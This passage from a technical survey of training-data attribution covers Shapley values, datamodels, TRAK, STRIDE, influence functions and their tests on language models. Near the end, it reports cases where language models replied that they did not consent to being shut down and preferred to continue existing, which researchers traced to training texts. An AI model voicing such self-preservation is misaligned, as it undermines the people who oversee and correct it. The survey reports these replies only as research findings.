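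In another experiment, they trained a classifier of skin lesions on 1,155 pictures from an image search and calculated the values using expert-labelled pictures. Removing the pictures with negative values and giving more weight to the valuable ones raised accuracy on other expert-labelled pictures from 29.6% to 37.8%.

### Datasets nobody would train on

Much of an example's Shapley value comes from adding it to tiny datasets. An example is equally likely to be added at any position, so the average gives every dataset size the same total weight. In the three-point case, half of the third point's value comes from the orders in which it is added first, when it is the model's only data.

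This matters more with realistic learning curves, because performance tends to rise steeply at first. Suppose a classifier is 50% accurate with no data, 90% with 1% of the data and 95% with all of it. Of the 45 percentage points to divide, 40 come from datasets with no more than 1% of the examples, so almost nine tenths of the credit would depend on what examples add to models that nobody would use.

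Wang and colleagues raise a related objection. The values describe an example's average contribution to models trained on different subsets, whereas people usually want to know its contribution to the model they deployed. The two can differ considerably, and random variation between training runs also makes the values noisy.

These objections seem decisive for debugging or for predicting the effect of a removal, but they are weaker when several owners have to divide the proceeds of pooled data. If any owner can withhold data, the performance of a model trained on the others' data is relevant to a fair agreement, even if nobody ever trains that model. Averaging over orders also avoids paying one owner more just for arriving first. But if a company already has most of the data it needs and one more owner offers to sell, the orders in which that owner arrives first have little relevance to the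 deal.

One response is to give every subset the same weight. *Data Banzhaf*, from appliedAI, describes a semivalue that does this and reports that its rankings are much more stable than those of Shapley values. Most subsets of a large dataset contain about half of the examples, so very small subsets have little effect on the values. Fitting a regression to the results of training on random subsets can give the same values. However, the values no longer add up to the total. In the three-point example they are 1/24, 1/24 and 31/24, which sum to 11/8 instead of 3/2.

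Other choices are also hard to settle by axiom. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls it a fundamental limitation that the values apply to one fixed dataset, and builds on a version that averages over datasets drawn from the same source. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, dispute the common assumption that the values are stable once the training data and the model are fixed. They argue that the make-up of the validation data, the separate data used to measure performance, can distort the values. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, argue that many decisions that affect the values lie outside the learning task, which threatens the fairness that the axioms seem to guarantee.

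Ghorbani and Zou wrote that a training example's value holds only for a particular algorithm, performance measure and dataset, and they did not propose paying people exactly according to it.

### Shapley values within one training run

In-Run Data Shapley, a method by Wang and colleagues, avoids retraining by applying the Shapley value to one training step at a time. Starting from the parameters θ_m that the real run had reached, they consider how the loss on a validation example would change if only some of the examples in the batch contributed to the next step. The method divides that change among the examples in the batch, then adds up each example's shares over the run.

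Under the first-order approximation behind path contributions, an example adds the same amount to the change in loss regardless of the order in which examples are added. Its Shapley value for a step is therefore its path contribution for that step, so TracIn with a gradient product at every step is also a Shapley value.

A second-order approximation also includes the curvature of the validation loss. The curvature adds an interaction for each pair of examples in the batch, and the Shapley value splits each interaction equally between the two. The example's value for that step gains the term

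½ η_m² ∇ℓ_i · H_f (∇ℓ₁ + ... + ∇ℓ_B),

where η_m is the step size, B is the number of examples in the batch and H_f is the Hessian of the validation loss, not of the training loss.

For the first step of the three-point run, take the target to be half the squared error on an input labelled 2. The three examples' first-order values are −1/4, −1/4 and −1, which sum to −1.5, while the true change was −1.219. Adding the second-order terms, 3/64, 3/64 and 12/64, gives the true change because the target is quadratic. The correction makes each example's value smaller in magnitude, since all three examples move the prediction in the same direction and the later part of that movement lowers the error less. For the same reason, near-copies in one batch shrink each other's values.

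Each step in In-Run Data Shapley starts from parameters that the full dataset produced. The sum over steps therefore isn't quite the loss change of a run that used only a subset of the data, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. In the three-point run with the prediction as the target, the third example and the weight decay together contribute 31.625 − 18.375 = 13.25 over a hundred steps, whereas a model trained on the third example alone would predict 2. In-Run Data Shapley avoids datasets that nobody would train on because it describes only one run, not training on smaller datasets. Its values depend on the length of training in the same way as path contributions.

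The method is fast because it avoids computing a separate gradient for every example, which would slow training badly. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the product of the layer's input and the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients therefore equals the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the derivatives, and ordinary training already computes these inputs and derivatives. With enough memory, the first-order version takes barely longer than normal training, and the second-order version takes about twice as long.

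### Results on GPT-2

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training the smallest GPT-2 model on the Pile, a large collection of text, with the copyrighted parts removed. The first-order approximation of the loss change in a single step was generally within 10% of the true change, and the second-order approximation within 4%.

They then trained on a subset of about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that around 16% of the texts had negative second-order values, meaning that those texts had raised the validation loss. Retraining without them reached a given test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering by influence functions also helped, but slightly less. This is good evidence that the values can identify unhelpful text, though it tests only their signs, not their sizes.

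The values also changed during training. For a mathematical validation text, general web pages had positive values in the first few steps, then briefly negative ones, and then settled near zero, while scientific papers contributed the most. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text teaches basic grammar and common knowledge early on.

In a last experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a text can contribute to an output that doesn't copy it. They had GPT-4 rewrite training passages, used the new versions as validation texts, and checked where each original passage ranked among about 320,000 training texts. The table gives the average ranks, with a ranking by shared words for comparison.

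| Validation text | In-Run Data Shapley, second order | Influence functions | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

In one case, the original was a Wikipedia passage about a band's new members, and the new text was a story about a violinist who tries jazz. Wang and colleagues conclude that the owners of such passages should receive some compensation, even when the output contains none of their wording. The ranks show that the method can detect a shared topic without shared words. But a royalty would depend on a passage's share of the loss reduction, and a passage ranked 142 could have a very small share.

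## Predicting what happens when groups of examples are removed

People who withdraw their work from a training set usually withdraw many examples at once. The standard estimate of the effect is the sum of the withdrawn examples' scores, but this sum is too small even in the three-point example. Removing both examples labelled 1 leaves only the example labelled 4, so the prediction rises by 1/2, to 4/2 = 2. The two leave-one-out effects add up to only 1/3, and the two influence scores add up to only 1/4.

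The estimates differ because they use different curvatures. The two examples have residuals of −1/2 each, so together they pull t down with a force of 1. Removing them raises t by 1 divided by the curvature of the remaining loss. The full loss has a curvature of 4, and each of the two examples contributes 1, so removing both leaves 2 and the true rise is 1/2. Influence scores use the full curvature of 4. Leave-one-out effects use 3, because each one excludes the curvature of the removed example but not that of its copy.

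The problem also appears when we remove the examples one at a time. Removing the first raises the prediction by 1/6, and then removing the second raises it by another 1/3. The second removal has twice the effect because it leaves no copy of the example in the training data.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose only two examples affect a certain parameter, both have the label 1, and the weight decay strength is 0.01. Training sets the parameter to 2/2.01 = 0.995 with both examples, 1/1.01 = 0.990 with one and 0 with neither. Each leave-one-out effect is about 0.005, so their sum predicts that removing both examples lowers the parameter by about 0.01, a hundredth of the true fall.

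### Datamodels

Instead of adding up the effects of single removals, we can train on many different subsets of the data and look for a pattern in the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a linear formula to those results:

output ≈ b + w₁m₁ + ... + w_n m_n.

Here m_i is 1 if example z_i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The formula uses no information about what the examples contain. Each target, such as one test image, has its own weights.

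The three-point dataset has only eight subsets, so we can train on all of them. The least-squares fit has intercept b = 3/8 and weights 1/24, 1/24 and 31/24, which are the examples' Banzhaf values. Each weight is the average prediction over the subsets that contain the example minus the average over those that don't.

| Training data | Actual prediction | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3/8 |
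| One label of 1 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Both labels of 1 | 2/3 | 11/24 |
| The label 4 | 2 | 5/3 |
| The label 4 and one label of 1 | 5/3 | 41/24 |
| Everything | 3/2 | 7/4 |

The datamodel correctly gives higher predictions whenever the label 4 is present. But it predicts 7/4 for the full dataset, where the true value is 3/2, and it gets the direction of the change wrong when we remove both labels of 1. Its prediction falls from 7/4 to 5/3, while retraining raises the true value from 3/2 to 2. Adding a label of 1 raises the prediction for some subsets and lowers it for others, and a single weight can represent only the average of these effects.

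Ilyas and colleagues keep the size of the subsets fixed, which makes a linear fit easier. Every subset of two examples in our dataset has a curvature of 3, so the prediction is the sum of the subset's labels divided by 3. However, fixing the size also means that different weights can fit equally well. The weights 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3 with no intercept fit all the pairs perfectly, and so do the weights 0, 0 and 1 with an intercept of 2/3. They penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is smaller for the second set.

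They applied the method to CIFAR-10 and to a collection of satellite images. For the main results on CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. One network took 17 seconds to train, and a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day. They trained another 150,000 networks on halves of the satellite data. They predicted the *margin*, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They used the same networks for every test image, so to explain more images they had to fit more formulas but not train more networks.

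On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. The correlation is this high partly because it pools many test images, some of which are easier than others whatever the training data. But the linear relation also held for individual images.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harder test, removing chosen groups from the full dataset, which is unlike any random half. For each test image, they removed 30 groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, some chosen by the datamodel and some by other methods. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite images. They also searched for the smallest group whose removal would make the network misclassify an image. For a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images they tried, removing 40 training images was enough,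 whereas the best alternative method would have needed to remove over 600. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of their estimates.

The fraction of data kept in each subset affects which relationships a datamodel captures. Suppose a test output is 1 if the training data include at least one of five near-copies, and 0 otherwise. A copy makes a difference only when the other four are absent. If each copy has a 50% chance of being in a subset, that happens one time in sixteen, so each copy gets a weight of about 0.06. With a 10% chance, the weight is about 0.66. Ilyas and colleagues saw the same pattern in CIFAR-10, where datamodels fitted to 10% subsets sometimes revealed near-duplicates of a test image that those fitted to 50% subsets did not. Larger subsets work better for an unusual image that depends on only a few training images, because smaller subsets leave out too much of the other training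 data.

Ilyas and colleagues admit that they had little reason to expect a linear formula to work for deep networks, and they leave open why it does.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the datamodel test into a measure that works for any attribution method. To calculate the *linear datamodeling score* for one test example, we draw equally sized random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. For every subset, we add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the trained models' outputs. A score of 1 means the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the outputs do, and a score near 0 means they do no better than chance.

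Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and averaged the outputs of five models per subset to reduce the effect of randomness in training. They then averaged the scores over 2,000 test examples. The tests of SOURCE and Integrated Influence also compared summed scores with the results of training on random subsets.

Datamodels do very well on this measure because they are fitted to the same kind of data, but they require thousands of trained models. Methods that use only one or a few models scored much lower in Park and colleagues' experiments.

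### TRAK

TRAK aims to match datamodels with far fewer trained models. It simplifies a network until a formula for logistic regression applies to it.

The first step is to *linearise* the network by approximating its output as a linear function of the parameters around their trained values. The gradient of the output with respect to the parameters then replaces the usual input features. For a classifier with two classes, training this simplified model is logistic regression.

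These gradients have one entry per parameter, often millions, so the second step compresses them. TRAK multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which leaves between 1,000 and 20,000 numbers per example. A classical result shows that such random projections approximately preserve dot products, and the later steps depend on the gradients only through their dot products.

The third step estimates each example's effect in the simplified model. Let φ_i be the compressed gradient for example z_i, φ the one for the test input, and p_i the probability that the network gives to the example's correct label. Then

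score of z_i = (1 − p_i) φ · (φ₁φ₁ᵀ + ... + φ_nφ_nᵀ)⁻¹ φ_i.

The TRAK score is again a weight times a similarity. Its formula comes from the Newton step for leaving one example out of a logistic regression, but Park and colleagues dropped the leverage correction and a factor for the model's uncertainty because neither made much difference. The matrix has no negative curvature, and TRAK adds no damping.

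With squared loss, the residual replaces 1 − p_i. For the three-point example, the matrix is 3, so the scores are −1/6, −1/6 and 5/6, which exactly match the leave-one-out effects. The match is partly luck, because TRAK ignores both the curvature of the weight decay and the leverage correction, and here the two omissions cancel.

In the fourth step, TRAK repeats the calculation for several networks trained on different random subsets, averages the weights and the similarities separately, and multiplies the averages. This makes the scores depend less on any one network's random seed. It also means they estimate the average effect of leaving an example out of a random subset, rather than the effect of leaving it out of the full dataset. An optional last step sets the smallest scores to zero and shrinks the rest. It helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on tasks with two classes.

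Park and colleagues report that TRAK's linear datamodeling scores were comparable to those of datamodels, while using over 100 times less computation on average. TRAK with 100 networks did about as well as datamodels with 50,000 at finding small groups of CIFAR-10 images whose removal causes a misclassification. Using partly trained networks, or several checkpoints from the same run, reduced the computation further without losing much accuracy.

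They also tested group removal on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. For each of 100 picture–caption pairs, they removed the 400 training pairs that a method ranked highest and retrained the model. A normalised measure of the match between picture and caption fell by 0.36 when they removed the pairs selected by TRAK, 0.11 when they removed the most similar pairs according to CLIP, and 0.04 when they removed those selected by TracIn. The pairs TRAK selected clearly mattered as groups, but this test doesn't measure how much any one pair contributed.

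### STRIDE

Training a large language model even a hundred times is impractical. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) try to imitate the effect of training on a subset without doing the training.

STRIDE leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small adjustment, or *steering operator*, for each of several hundred overlapping subsets of the training data. The operator uses the activations in one layer (the numbers the model computes there while processing a text) to shift the model's scores for the next word. STRIDE trains each operator to improve predictions on the texts in its own subset without changing predictions on other texts. It also trains the operators so that their effects are as close as possible to sums of contributions from individual texts.

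To explain a new output, STRIDE applies each operator in turn and records how much the loss changes. If the effects are additive, each change is approximately the sum of the contributions of the texts in the corresponding subset. This gives one equation per subset. The largest setting has 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million texts, so the equations have infinitely many solutions. STRIDE chooses among them by assuming influence is *sparse*, meaning only a few texts matter for any one output. To find a sparse solution, it uses the same penalty on absolute values that datamodels use.

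A theorem guarantees that k influential texts out of n can be recovered exactly from a number of suitably arranged subsets proportional to k log(n/k). For 50 influential texts, k log(n/k) is about 617. Dagli and colleagues compare this with their 1,000 subsets, but the theorem leaves out a constant factor, so 1,000 may not be enough.

Some of the evidence for these assumptions is weak. Dagli and colleagues report that a small fraction of texts accounted for most of the influence in several datasets, and that STRIDE's solutions were highly sparse. But we would expect the penalty to produce sparse solutions whether or not real influence is sparse. In a better check, they replaced the arrangement of subsets that the theorem favours with one that it doesn't cover, and the linear datamodeling score fell. Additivity is harder to check from the operators' effects, because the operators were trained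 to be additive. The main independent test is whether the recovered contributions predict ground-truth results for subsets of the pre-training data.

Dagli and colleagues ran this test on four language models, using 256 subsets and 500 test texts for each. The table gives the average linear datamodeling scores. LoGRA is a version of influence functions that compresses gradients, and AirRep learns text representations suited to attribution.

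| Model's parameters | Shared words | LoGRA | AirRep | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 0.084 | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
| 537 million | 0.095 | 0.127 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| 897 million | 0.086 | 0.114 | 0.144 | 0.160 |
| 1.38 billion | 0.089 | 0.114 | Not feasible | 0.167 |

STRIDE had the highest score every time. On the largest model it took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA and 116 for AirRep. But a rank correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ranks, and the scores varied a good deal around their averages. For models fine-tuned on instructions or conversations, STRIDE did better than AirRep on two datasets and worse on two others.

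Dagli and colleagues say that STRIDE has a strong causal grounding because they fit the operators to the results of retraining on subsets. This contradicts their description of the training, in which no models are retrained. The operators instead learn from the texts in each subset, which is faster, but means that only the final scores can be used to judge whether they imitate retraining.

### Correcting the sum

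Other researchers keep the single trained model and add a correction to the summed influence scores. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* takes account of how the curvature changes when a group leaves. If the group makes up a fraction p of the data, the method first divides the summed influence by 1 − p, because the remaining examples have to resist less data pulling the other way. It then adds a term proportional to

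p/(1 − p) × (I − H⁻¹H_U) × (the first-order change in the parameters),

where H is the average curvature of all the examples and H_U that of the group. The term vanishes if the group is typical. If the group's curvature is above average, removing it moves the parameters further.

In the three-point example, we can treat the weight decay as a fourth example with label 0, so the two examples labelled 1 are half the data. Dividing their summed influence of 1/4 by 1/2 gives the true rise, 1/2. The extra term is zero because all four examples have the same curvature.

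The second-order term grows with the square of the fraction removed, so researchers can usually ignore it for single examples. When the experimenters removed half the training data from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, including the term improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by over 55%. In deep networks, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimate was good across different groups.

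Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct a different error. They keep the first-order estimate of how the parameters move but allow for the curvature of the target function. If u_i is the estimated parameter change from removing example z_i, and H_f is the Hessian of the target function, the extra term is

½ (sum of u_i · H_f u_j over all pairs i and j in the group).

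Each example also pairs with itself. When the target is a test loss, a positive value for two different examples means they affect the loss in similar ways and are partly redundant. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two examples with similar inputs are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. Adding a complementary pair to the training data helps more than the sum of the two examples' separate effects.

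The term is zero when the target function is linear in the parameters, so it doesn't improve the estimate of 1/4 for the three-point prediction. It does change the estimate if the target is half the squared error on a test input labelled 2. In that case, removing both examples labelled 1 lowers the error from 1/8 to 0.

| Estimate | Change in prediction | Change in half the squared error |
|---|---|---|
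| Summed influence scores | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| Corrected parameter change only | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Interaction term only | 1/4 | −3/32 |
| Both corrections | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| Retraining | 1/2 | −1/8 |

The plain sum gives the right change in the squared error only because two mistakes cancel. It understates how far the parameter moves and doesn't account for the error falling more slowly as the prediction approaches 2. Correcting only one of these mistakes makes the estimate worse.

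Heo and colleagues tested the interaction term on six combinations of real datasets and models, from logistic regression to a small image network, and it improved the rank correlation with group retraining in all of them. They also used the term to choose training data one example at a time, penalising candidates that overlap with those already chosen. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, this method beat the other influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks, whereas standard influence scores did worse than choosing at random.

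Choi and colleagues note that a group's total influence can be close to zero either because its members have little effect or because their large effects cancel. They measure the spread of the members' scores and find that totals tend to be less accurate for groups with a larger spread. In one group of handwritten digits, they found two clusters with opposite effects on several classes.

Their correction splits a group into clusters and gives each cluster's estimated parameter change its own multiplier. To choose the multipliers, they add a term to the linearised PBRF objective to subtract the group's own curvature. For a removal, this term is −½ δ · G_U δ, where δ is the total parameter change and G_U is the group's total Gauss–Newton curvature. With a single cluster, the correction doubles the three-point estimate from 1/4 to the correct 1/2. More clusters help when different parts of the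 group need different corrections.

For a classifier of dogs and fish with 30% of the training data removed, R² (a measure of accuracy that is 1 for perfect predictions) rose from 0.891 with one multiplier to 0.945 with two clusters. For an image network with 1% removed, R² rose from 0.965 to 0.975. Clustering the gradients by ordinary distance worked about as well as using the curvature, and in one test it reduced the clustering time from 59 seconds to 0.3 seconds. Choi and colleagues compared their estimates with the PBRF, not with full retraining.

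### What a high score means for one example

A high linear datamodeling score is evidence that sums of attribution scores can rank training sets of a certain size, but it is much weaker evidence that the score for any one example is accurate.

In the three-point example, a subset of two gives a prediction of 5/3 if it includes the example with label 4, and 2/3 if it doesn't. Influence scores, label shares, representer contributions and Shapley values all rank these subsets correctly, so each has a perfect linear datamodeling score of 1. But the first example's number is −1/8 as an influence score, 1/4 as a label share, −1/2 as a representer contribution and 1/12 as a Shapley value. The ranking stays the same if we multiply every score by a positive constant or, when all the subsets are the same size, add a constant to every score, because that changes every subset's sum by the same amount.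 We therefore can't use the measure to determine whether an example raised or lowered the output, or by how much.

In a large dataset, an error in one example's score also has little effect on the sums. If 50,000 examples had independent effects of equal size, setting one score to zero would lower a perfect correlation by only about 0.00001. The measure is more informative about an example whose effect is much larger than the others', because an error in its score would change the order of many subsets.

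The size of the subsets used in the test also matters. Scores that do well on random halves of the data describe what an example adds to half a dataset, which may differ from what it adds to the full dataset. Park and colleagues found that TRAK's scores still worked on subsets of other sizes, though less well.

A low score doesn't always mean the attribution is wrong. Park and colleagues point out that if the output isn't close to a linear function of which examples are present, no set of additive scores can predict it well. Noise between training runs also lowers the score unless the experimenter averages over enough models.

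The best way to test a claim about one example is to remove that example and retrain, preferably several times. One claim that needs this kind of test comes from Dagli and colleagues, who asked a language model with seven billion parameters to complete a sentence beginning "When humans try to shut me down". The model's reply was defiant, and STRIDE traced it to advice for federal contractors on what to do during a US government shutdown. The linear datamodeling scores came from other, smaller models, so they provide little evidence about this one text. If retraining without the text left the reply unchanged, other texts about shutdowns might have taken its place, so a convincing test would have to remove those as well.

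## Tests on language models

STRIDE may have picked out the text about a government shutdown only because its wording matched the prompt. This problem is common with language models, because a text can get a high score either for teaching the model something relevant to an output or just for sharing the output's wording. To tell these cases apart, researchers first had to compute scores for models far too large for exact curvature calculations.

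### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Most approximations start from the Gauss–Newton Hessian. For cross-entropy loss, this matrix equals the *Fisher information matrix*, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss on a next word sampled from the model's predictions.

*Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or K-FAC, simplifies this matrix in two ways. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer's weights get a separate block. It then uses the fact that the gradient for a linear layer is a product, adᵀ, of the layer's input a and the derivative d of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If a and d are statistically independent, the block is approximately

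A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ddᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. Inverting the product only requires inverting A and S separately. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block has about 5.6 trillion entries, while A and S together have about 10 million.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and that a = 1 and d = 2 half the time, while a = 2 and d = 1 the other half. The gradient is always 2, so its average square is 4. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of d², which gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The *eigenvalue-corrected* version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the gradient's average square along each one directly, which gives the correct value of 4 in this example. With more weights, EK-FAC is still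 approximate because its directions come from K-FAC.

The correction takes another pass through the data and may not be worth it. When Sindlinger and colleagues applied the curvature in the same way with and without the correction, the rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. How they applied the curvature mattered more. One scheme saves computation by scoring many queries together with simplified gradients, and its rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other schemes. That comparison used just 16 pairs of queries per topic.

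*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which avoids the full parameter space by compressing each gradient with a random projection, as TRAK does. In place of the Hessian, it uses the *autocorrelation matrix* of the compressed gradients ĝ, which is the average of ĝĝᵀ. This matrix approximates the curvature only loosely, because it is computed with the words that actually came next in the training texts instead of words sampled from the model. TrackStar also mixes in a matrix computed from the queries, to reduce the weight of directions that would otherwise dominate every score. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, TrackStar could score every candidate text without a keyword search to narrow the field first.

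Plain *gradient similarity* leaves out curvature altogether, which amounts to TracIn with only the final checkpoint.

Even with an efficient approximation of the curvature, researchers have to compute a gradient for every training text. According to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), ranking all the training texts for one query takes about as much computation as training the model did. Researchers therefore usually score a sample of the texts. Some also leave out the attention layers, which pass information between words, and use only the *MLP* layers, which process each word's representation separately. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that using only the MLP layers lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from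 0.612 to 0.523 in a small language model. According to the paper, this loss isn't substantial, though it is about 15%.

### Rates, relevance and normalised scores

Many of these studies also rescale the scores. Texts with very large gradients tend to rank highest for every query, so TrackStar and Sindlinger et al. correct each gradient for curvature and then divide it by its length, which makes the score a cosine similarity between −1 and 1.

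The three-point example has only one parameter, so every gradient is either positive or negative. Normalising changes the influence scores from −1/8, −1/8 and 5/8 to −1, −1 and 1. The signs stay the same, but the example labelled 4 no longer looks more influential than the others. A normalised score is therefore no longer a rate of change, although it may still rank texts well by how closely they relate to a query.

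That leaves rates and relevance to test. An experimenter can check a rate by changing the weight on some examples, retraining, and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. To check relevance, the experimenter can read the high-scoring texts to see whether they contain what the model needed to learn. Each experiment below uses one of these checks, or some of both. None checks whether the scores add up to the output, so none tests the scores as shares of it.

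### The first results at scale

In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million. The target function was the log-probability of a particular reply to a prompt.

In the best-known example, an assistant says that it does not consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. For an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with the reply but had little or no connection to it in meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America and another about a struggling coalition government. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with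 the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* describes the same trend in other queries. For a math word problem, the most influential text for the smaller model merely contained the word "clip", while the one for the larger model explained how to solve a similar problem. When the researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, the English texts that had influenced the original also influenced the translations, much more strongly in larger models. A small fraction of texts accounted for most of the influence, but no single text had enough to suggest the model was reproducing it.

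Even in the large models, a training text's influence fell to almost nothing if the text contained two key phrases in the opposite order from the query. This is surprising because the models seem to match texts by theme, and it suggests that learning from "A, then B" may not help a model much with "B, then A".

These results show what the method finds but don't establish what caused the reply. Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against the proximal Bregman response function, not against retraining, and they say they didn't examine how well that function captures the training phenomena of interest. They searched only part of the training data. The assistant had also been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset), but they computed influence on the models before fine-tuning. If the wish to go on living expressed in the reply came from the fine-tuning data, this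 analysis would have missed the source.

### Facts and reasoning

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the same approach to test whether language models reason or just look up answers. They scored 5 million training documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions on simple arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations.

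For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when one of the 5 million documents contained it. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, while different factual questions depended on mostly different documents. For reasoning questions, code was overrepresented both among the documents that most raised the probability of the model's working and among those that most lowered it.

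Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from worked examples and apply them to new numbers. I find it hard to rule out that the correlations come partly from shared format and vocabulary. Questions about slopes resemble each other in these as well as in method, so a document that makes the model better at writing in that format would also influence all of them. The content of the documents is better evidence for the conclusion, because for most slope queries the top 100 contained formulas or code for computing a slope several times.

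The researchers checked the scores by retraining, though on a smaller problem. When they removed influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed documents at random or by gradient similarity. This result supports the ranking in fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether removing the slope documents from the original training data would have hurt the model's ability to find slopes.

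They also divide each score by the information content of the reply, to compare long replies with short ones. The result looks like the percentage of the reply that a document explains, but these numbers need not add up to 100% across documents.

### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier studies never isolated the property under study. A text about Paris might score highly for a question about France because of the fact it contains or because of something else that tends to appear with that fact. Their experiment controls for this by removing the evidence.

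The researchers choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and train one model on all the data and another on only the sentences without that property. They keep the test sentences that the first model handles correctly and the second gets wrong, since the first model presumably learned these from the sentences the second never saw. They then measure the *precision* in the top ten, which is the proportion of the ten highest-scoring training sentences that have the property.

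The models were versions of GPT-2, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar test was a pair of sentences that differed only in whether they were acceptable, and a model passed if it assigned the acceptable one a higher probability. The table gives the results for the largest training set. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Construction | Acceptable and unacceptable | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Best precision in top ten |
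|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% |
| Words like "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

To get these precisions, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the acceptable sentence minus their influence on the unacceptable one. The subtraction removes influence that comes from content the two sentences share, such as boys and injuries. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the ranking was much worse without the subtraction. This matters in practice because someone investigating a real output usually has no matching wrong version to subtract.

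The facts tested were statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. The best precision was 35% for the model trained on general text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. Both are still far better than chance. If 1,000 of 5 million sentences supported a fact, a random choice would be right 0.02% of the time.

With K-FAC on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences named both entities, while 66% named just one. Some were only fragments, such as a city followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to the normalisation, because a single name makes up a much larger share of a very short text.

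#### Keyword search and indirect evidence

BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, found reflexives with 100% precision, compared with 30% for the best influence method. It matched the best method on question word order and did worse on everything else. The comparison on facts is slightly unfair to BM25, because subtracting the wrong answer leaves it only the name of the right answer to search for. BM25 did much better without the subtraction.

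BM25 has no access to the model, so its perfect result can't reflect what the model learned. It finds sentences with "himself" because the query contains "himself". Precision therefore measures whether a method finds the texts that the experimenters expected, and a method could score badly by finding other texts that the model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues found signs of this. Many of the sentences without the full construction had part of it, so "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model with "the boy hurt himself".

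K-FAC was the most consistent method, with the best results on all four constructions. TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. These results come from small models with one architecture and a single random seed. The filters also missed some sentences, which may be why removing the "there" sentences had so little effect. Filtering worked even less well for facts, lowering accuracy on the supported facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

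In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the unexpected sentences matter. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and scored every sentence for its influence on each of 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, then retrained the models with the same starting parameters and data order.

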